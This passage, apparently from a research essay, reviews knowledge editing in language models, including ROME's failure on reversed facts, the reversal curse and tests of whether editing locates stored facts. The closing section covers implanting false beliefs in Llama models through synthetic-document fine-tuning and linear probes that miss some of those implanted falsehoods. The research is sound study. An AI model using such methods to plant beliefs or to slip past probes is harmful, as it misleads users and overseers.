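- In some views for each direction it also hides part of the relation, so that the edit depends less on the exact wording.

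The method averages the keys for each direction and finds one value that works for all of that direction's views. It then writes both pairs into the weights with ROME's kind of update. These are the results on BAKE for LLaDA-8B and a second model, Dream-7B, in per cent:

| Edit | LLaDA, open | LLaDA, yes-or-no | Dream, open | Dream, yes-or-no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.35 | 30.59 | 20.26 | 18.15 |
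| Forward only | 22.52 | 38.88 | 20.13 | 32.13 |
| Both directions, relation always visible | 42.03 | 41.03 | 72.97 | 44.12 |
| Both directions, relation partly hidden (Multi-View Edit) | 63.24 | 55.60 | 83.57 | 55.75 |

A forward edit alone did not improve performance on open reverse questions, even though these models can use context on both sides. Thus, a model's ability to represent the reverse direction is not enough for an edit to carry over to it. Guo and colleagues also measured the fraction of the installed change that each prompt activates. This is the overlap from the key-overlap rule, scaled so that the edit's own key scores 1. In LLaDA, open reverse questions activated only 0.08 of a forward edit, compared with about 0.61 for paraphrases. Adding a reverse key raised the figure for reverse questions to 0.56, and the full method raised it to 0.61. Prompts about other subjects stayed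 at 0.03.

This experiment isolates the effect of BIRD having no key for the object. The wording of the question also matters. Partly hiding the relation added another 21 points on LLaDA's open questions, and the gain remained when the researchers used the same number of views with and without hiding.

The yes-or-no scores did rise after a forward edit, by 8 points on LLaDA and 14 on Dream, which fits the idea that such questions trigger the edit because they name its subject. But the results also expose a problem with RJS, because the unedited diffusion models already answered "yes" to 31% and 18% of the questions, whereas BAKE gives every unedited model a score of zero. Guo and colleagues point out that BAKE's filter checks only the open question, so an unedited model may still answer "yes" to the yes-or-no version. They suspect that the zero was assumed rather than measured. If so, the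 RJS scores for ROME, BIRD and IKE overstate what those methods achieved, although BIRD's small lead over ROME would remain. Guo and colleagues did not measure the true baseline for GPT-J or LLaMA-2.

The open scores are not directly comparable with IKE's. Guo and colleagues count an answer as correct if it is more probable than the old one, as in the 2023 version of BAKE, and the unedited models passed about a fifth of the questions. They also used the same 4,694 edits that gave the LLaDA results to choose one setting, the position of the edit within the subject's name. On 1,000 separate edits, LLaDA scored a similar 61.0% on open questions. The method also requires labels for the subject, relation and object in a sentence, which BAKE supplies but an ordinary user might not.

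Multi-View Edit in effect makes two edits, which Meng and colleagues had said a change in both directions would require. Someone using ROME could do something similar by making a second edit with England as the subject, so that the model completes "The capital of England is" with "Paris". BAKE's reverse question would then be little more than a paraphrase of the second edit, and a correct answer would no longer show that the model had inferred the reversed fact from the first. Multi-View Edit's scores likewise show only that a model can store a reversed fact and retrieve it under new wordings, whereas in Kim and colleagues' models the forward edit alone changed the reverse answer.

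## What the failure says about where facts are stored

If changing one fact takes two edits, it is less clear that locate-and-edit methods find the place where a model stores it. The argument of Meng and colleagues has three steps:

1. Causal tracing shows that the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject, strongly affect whether the model recalls a fact.
2. Writing a new value there changes the model's answer, including its answers to paraphrases.
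3. Therefore, these layers store the fact.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" describes two tests of where GPT-2 XL stores facts. In the first, restoring MLP outputs at the last token of the subject recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the correct answer's lost probability on average, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. The second test applied ROME at many combinations of layer and token. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject, and generalization peaked at layer 18. The paper's conjecture is that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact equally well.

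The reverse failure is consistent with the first two steps, since the tracing prompts gave the subject and asked for the object, and ROME does change the answers to such prompts. It counts against the third step, specifically the words "the fact". "Paris is the capital of England" and "The capital of England is Paris" state the same fact. Rewriting that fact should have changed the answers to prompts in both directions, so ROME evidently rewrites something less than the fact.

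### An association in one direction

The claim that facts are stored in the middle layers could be narrowed least by assuming that a layer stores a link from the subject to the object but not from the object to the subject. The middle layers would then hold what the model retrieves about Paris when it reads "Paris". This fits both the near-zero scores on BAKE and Guo and colleagues' success once they added a second key for the object.

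An edit that holds in only one direction is weak evidence that the model stored the original fact that way too. By the key-overlap rule, ROME's edits should work in only one direction however the model stored the old fact. The failure may therefore reflect how ROME edits facts more than how the model stores them.

### Patterns of words

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) go further in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, arguing that MLP weights hold "token expression patterns", which govern the words a model produces but are not knowledge. They reason that a model that knew a fact would still apply it if the sentence were reversed or a word replaced with a synonym. They tested whether ROME's edits held under both changes in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B.

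The symmetry test used capitals. In 234 items, the researchers edited which country a city was the capital of, for example changing the answer to "Ottawa is the capital of" from Canada to Italy, and then gave the model "The capital of Italy is". In another 703, they edited a country's capital and asked about the city. The synonymy test had 568 items in which they edited a person's field of work and then asked for the person's occupation. If an edit moved Anaxagoras from philosophy to linguistics, the model should prefer "linguist" to "philosopher". In both tests, an edit passed if the new answer became more probable than the old one. ROME succeeded on 96% to 100% of the edited prompts themselves, but Niu and colleagues report much lower scores for symmetry and synonymy.

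The symmetry result agrees with BAKE, but it cannot distinguish a word pattern from a one-way association, because either would fail the test. The synonymy test looks better suited to this, since the question still names Anaxagoras. A link to linguistics as a subject should make "linguist" more likely, while a link to the word "linguistics" need not. However, the test prompt was "Anaxagoras is a", and ROME penalizes changes to how the model completes that exact phrase. The method therefore discourages the change the test measures, so a low score is weaker evidence about storage than it seems.

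Niu and colleagues also have evidence from grammar that does not depend on ROME. They searched for grammar neurons in BERT, an older model trained to fill in hidden words, using the procedure that the Knowledge Neurons method uses to locate facts. They found one neuron linked to "this" and "that" and another linked to "these" and "those". Switching off the plural neuron made plural words such as "these" and "several" less likely, along with "scattered", which is not grammatically plural but often precedes plural nouns. So a procedure meant to locate facts also locates grammar, and its results partly reflect which words tend to occur together. This is a good reason not to call the contents of those neurons knowledge. It is weaker evidence about the layers that ROME edits, because switching off the neurons reversed the model's choice between singular and plural in at most 5.2% of cases, whereas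 ROME nearly always changes the answer it targets.

### A separate entry for each direction

A third possibility is that the model stores each direction separately and the edit changed only one of the two entries. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) looked for such entries in models that had overcome the reversal curse. They compared ordinary next-word training with BERT's method, which hides words and predicts them from the words on both sides, and with a version of next-word training that puts a copy of each sentence, with some words hidden, before the full sentence. They trained the models on many facts in both directions and tested them on facts the models had seen in only one.

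Ordinary training scored near zero on the reversed facts. The alternatives did better, but only if the model sometimes had to predict the entity that the reverse question asks for (accuracy in per cent):

| Test facts | Hidden words | Next word, with masked copy | Entity never predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple symbols | 100 | 99.5 | 0 |
| Nonsense words | 60.2 | 16.7 | 0 |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4 | 45.0 | 0 |

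The researchers then compared the models' internal vectors for 20 facts and their reversals. A fact and its reversal lay far apart. They also trained a linear classifier on the differences between the vectors, to distinguish fact-reversal pairs from pairs of different facts. It could not distinguish reversals from unrelated facts in the models trained with masked copies, and mostly could not distinguish them from other facts about the same entity in the models trained on hidden words. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a second entry for the reverse direction rather than one representation that serves both.

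If the same is true of editing, this would explain why "London" stays as likely as before, because ROME rewrites the entry that leads from Paris and leaves the one that leads from England. But the study concerns training, not editing, and a linear test cannot rule out a more complicated link between the two directions. The researchers also took the vectors at the point where the model gives its answer. Since the forward and reverse questions have different answers, their vectors would likely differ somewhat even if both questions drew on a shared record. Separate entries are also not inevitable, since a single matrix described a relation in both directions in some of Kim and colleagues' small models.

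### Methods that locate nothing also fail

All three readings treat the failure as a clue to how the edited layers store facts. But fine-tuning and MEND, which don't trace facts to a location, also failed nearly all of BAKE's open reverse questions. Ordinary training fails as well. *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on facts about Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities failed completely, even with several attempts at each question. Training a model to reason before it answers helped somewhat, and putting the facts in the prompt worked best.

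If editing methods fail similarly whether or not they assume a fact is stored in a particular place, the failure isn't evidence against localization in particular. It may come from how these models learn. What they learn can still help with reversed questions. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) found that models trained on "A is B" can answer the reversed question in multiple-choice form, which shows both names. BAKE's yes-or-no questions also show both names, and they are likewise easier than its open ones.

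Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, propose that the cause is a form of the binding problem, which in cognitive science is the question of how a brain or network combines scattered information into a single concept. They suggest that a transformer forms one representation of "Paris" in its lower layers when it reads the name and another in its upper layers when it is about to produce the name, and that it fails to connect the two.

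To test this, the researchers first removed names and gave each entity and relation its own learned vector. A standard transformer learned six pairs of inverse relations from up to 100,000 entities, then had to reverse facts it had seen in only one direction about other entities. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the right answer always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second, was between 0.81 and 0.975. When the researchers gave each entity a two-token name, like a first and last name, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

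Wang and Sun also point to interference between concepts. Let a and b be the vectors for two concepts, and α and β the hidden activations that produce them. One training step with learning rate η and loss L changes a by:

Δa = −η‖α‖² ∂L/∂a − η(αᵀβ) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the intended change. The second term comes from the other concept and grows with the overlap αᵀβ, much as a ROME edit affects other prompts in proportion to how much their keys overlap. Names that share tokens tend to overlap more.

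A model redesigned to predict the representation of the next concept instead of its name learned to reverse facts. It did worse when it had more layers or when more entities shared a name token, as the interference account predicts. Giving concepts more separate representations improved it further. But the design requires researchers to know in advance where the concepts are in the text, and Wang and Sun say the underlying problem is far from solved.

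ROME's key may capture Paris only as a name the model reads, while the reverse question needs Paris as a name the model produces. If so, an edit could be in the right place for the forward question and still not affect the reverse one.

### Whether the curse is a fundamental limit

*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Xutao Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that next-word models cannot recall facts in reverse. The researchers add sentences to the training data that link an entity to itself, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These sentences contain no new information, but the researchers prove that they are enough to make reversal work in a one-layer transformer.

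The proof relies on the tendency of gradient descent to find weights with a small nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which favours simple, low-rank matrices. A simplified case with one couple shows the idea. Let the columns stand for the inputs Alice and Bob and the rows for the same two names as outputs. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" sets the lower-left entry to 1, and the reverse answer depends on the upper-right entry, x:

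- With only the forward fact, the matrix is [[0, x], [1, 0]]. Its nuclear norm is 1 + |x|, which is smallest at x = 0, so the model learns nothing about the reverse.
- With the two identity facts, the matrix is [[1, x], [1, 1]]. Its nuclear norm is about 2.24 at x = 0 but only 2 at x = 1, so the simplest solution includes the reverse fact.

The full proof constrains the margins between right and wrong answers rather than single entries. It also assumes that the model already represents "wife" as the exact opposite of "husband", which may not be true of a real model.

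The researchers then fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters on 100 invented couples. It answered almost no reverse questions when trained on forward facts alone, but about 50% when the training data included the added sentences. This required several copies of each forward fact and sentences of the form "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice", since the plain version, "The name of Alice is Alice", did not work here. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the names were single-token numbers but only 10% for three-token names. The model sometimes took a shortcut and named Bob as his own wife.

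In the successful sentence, the model must produce "Alice" after the word "wife" and a description of Bob. This is close to training the reverse direction, and it agrees with Coda-Forno and colleagues' finding that a model must be trained to predict the entity. Still, no training sentence stated that Bob's wife is Alice. The failure therefore depends at least partly on the training data, so a theory of where facts are stored cannot explain it by itself.

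### Direct tests of the location claim

The failure of edits to hold in reverse doesn't show that the edits were made where the model stores the facts. An edit could fail in reverse even if it was made in the right place, and could hold in reverse even if it was made somewhere the model had never stored the fact. Testing the location claim requires comparing where the edit was made with where the model stored the fact.

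In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether ROME works better on layers where causal tracing finds a fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J knew and edited each one at several layers. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results explained only another 0.1%. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, yet edits inside that range still worked.

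ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which may weaken the result because it leaves little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held for paraphrases and neighbouring facts, for MEMIT and fine-tuning, and for GPT-2 XL. Even in a version of the editing task designed to resemble causal tracing, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance.

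If edits succeed regardless of where tracing finds the fact, their success does not confirm the tracing. This breaks the link between the first two steps of the locate-and-edit argument, which the reverse failure cannot do. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a fact and that some happen to do so. This resembles Meng and colleagues' conjecture about interchangeable middle layers, but it makes the location of a particular fact a poor guide to editing it. Hase and colleagues also think that tracing correctly showed the importance of the subject's last token.

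Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the inference from the second step to the third. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads (the units that make up its attention modules). Earlier work had identified 16 heads that seemed to encode truthfulness, and simple edits to them worked much better than edits to random heads. Wang and Veitch then searched for the best possible edit at each set of heads. With these edits, the 16 chosen heads did about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, but 16 random heads often did too. When they tested 24 heads one at a time, five matched full fine-tuning, and none of the five had stood out beforehand.

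A successful edit therefore shows that a location can control a behaviour, but it doesn't show that the behaviour was stored there. However, truthfulness is a broad tendency, and it may be easier to influence from many places than the answer to one question about Paris. Wang and Veitch also edited attention heads rather than MLP layers. Their result weakens the general inference from a successful edit to a storage location, but it doesn't show that any particular fact is stored elsewhere.

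### A changed answer and a changed belief

A new answer to a forward question doesn't show that a model has lost the old fact or treats the new one as true, which is a practical problem for AI safety. In an example from Niu and colleagues, ROME changed GPT-2 XL's answer for the capital of Canada from Ottawa to Rome. Given "Ottawa is the capital of", the edited model still continued with "Canada". If someone used such an edit to remove dangerous information, the model might no longer give it when asked about a substance by name, but still name the substance when given a description.

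Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models believe implanted facts. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, for example that cakes should bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. They compared three methods: a persuasive prompt, AlphaEdit, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. They then had the model write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance costs, and challenged its belief over several turns of debate.

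AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one aspect of a fact without producing a coherent belief. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to AlphaEdit, because the researchers had to break a description of several paragraphs into single-sentence edits, although they tried several variants and used the best. Models given the false fact in the prompt applied it widely but often abandoned it when challenged. Putting the fact in the prompt also gave the best reverse scores on BAKE, so an edit can hold in both directions without being a stable belief.

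Training on synthetic documents worked best. For most kinds of fact, the models kept the implanted belief when challenged, and in a test on Qwen3-32B, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues also implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained linear classifiers to tell true statements from false ones using the model's internal vectors. The classifiers caught most of the false facts, but when the facts were implanted with synthetic documents, they missed all the false ones about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

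The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified the law as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.
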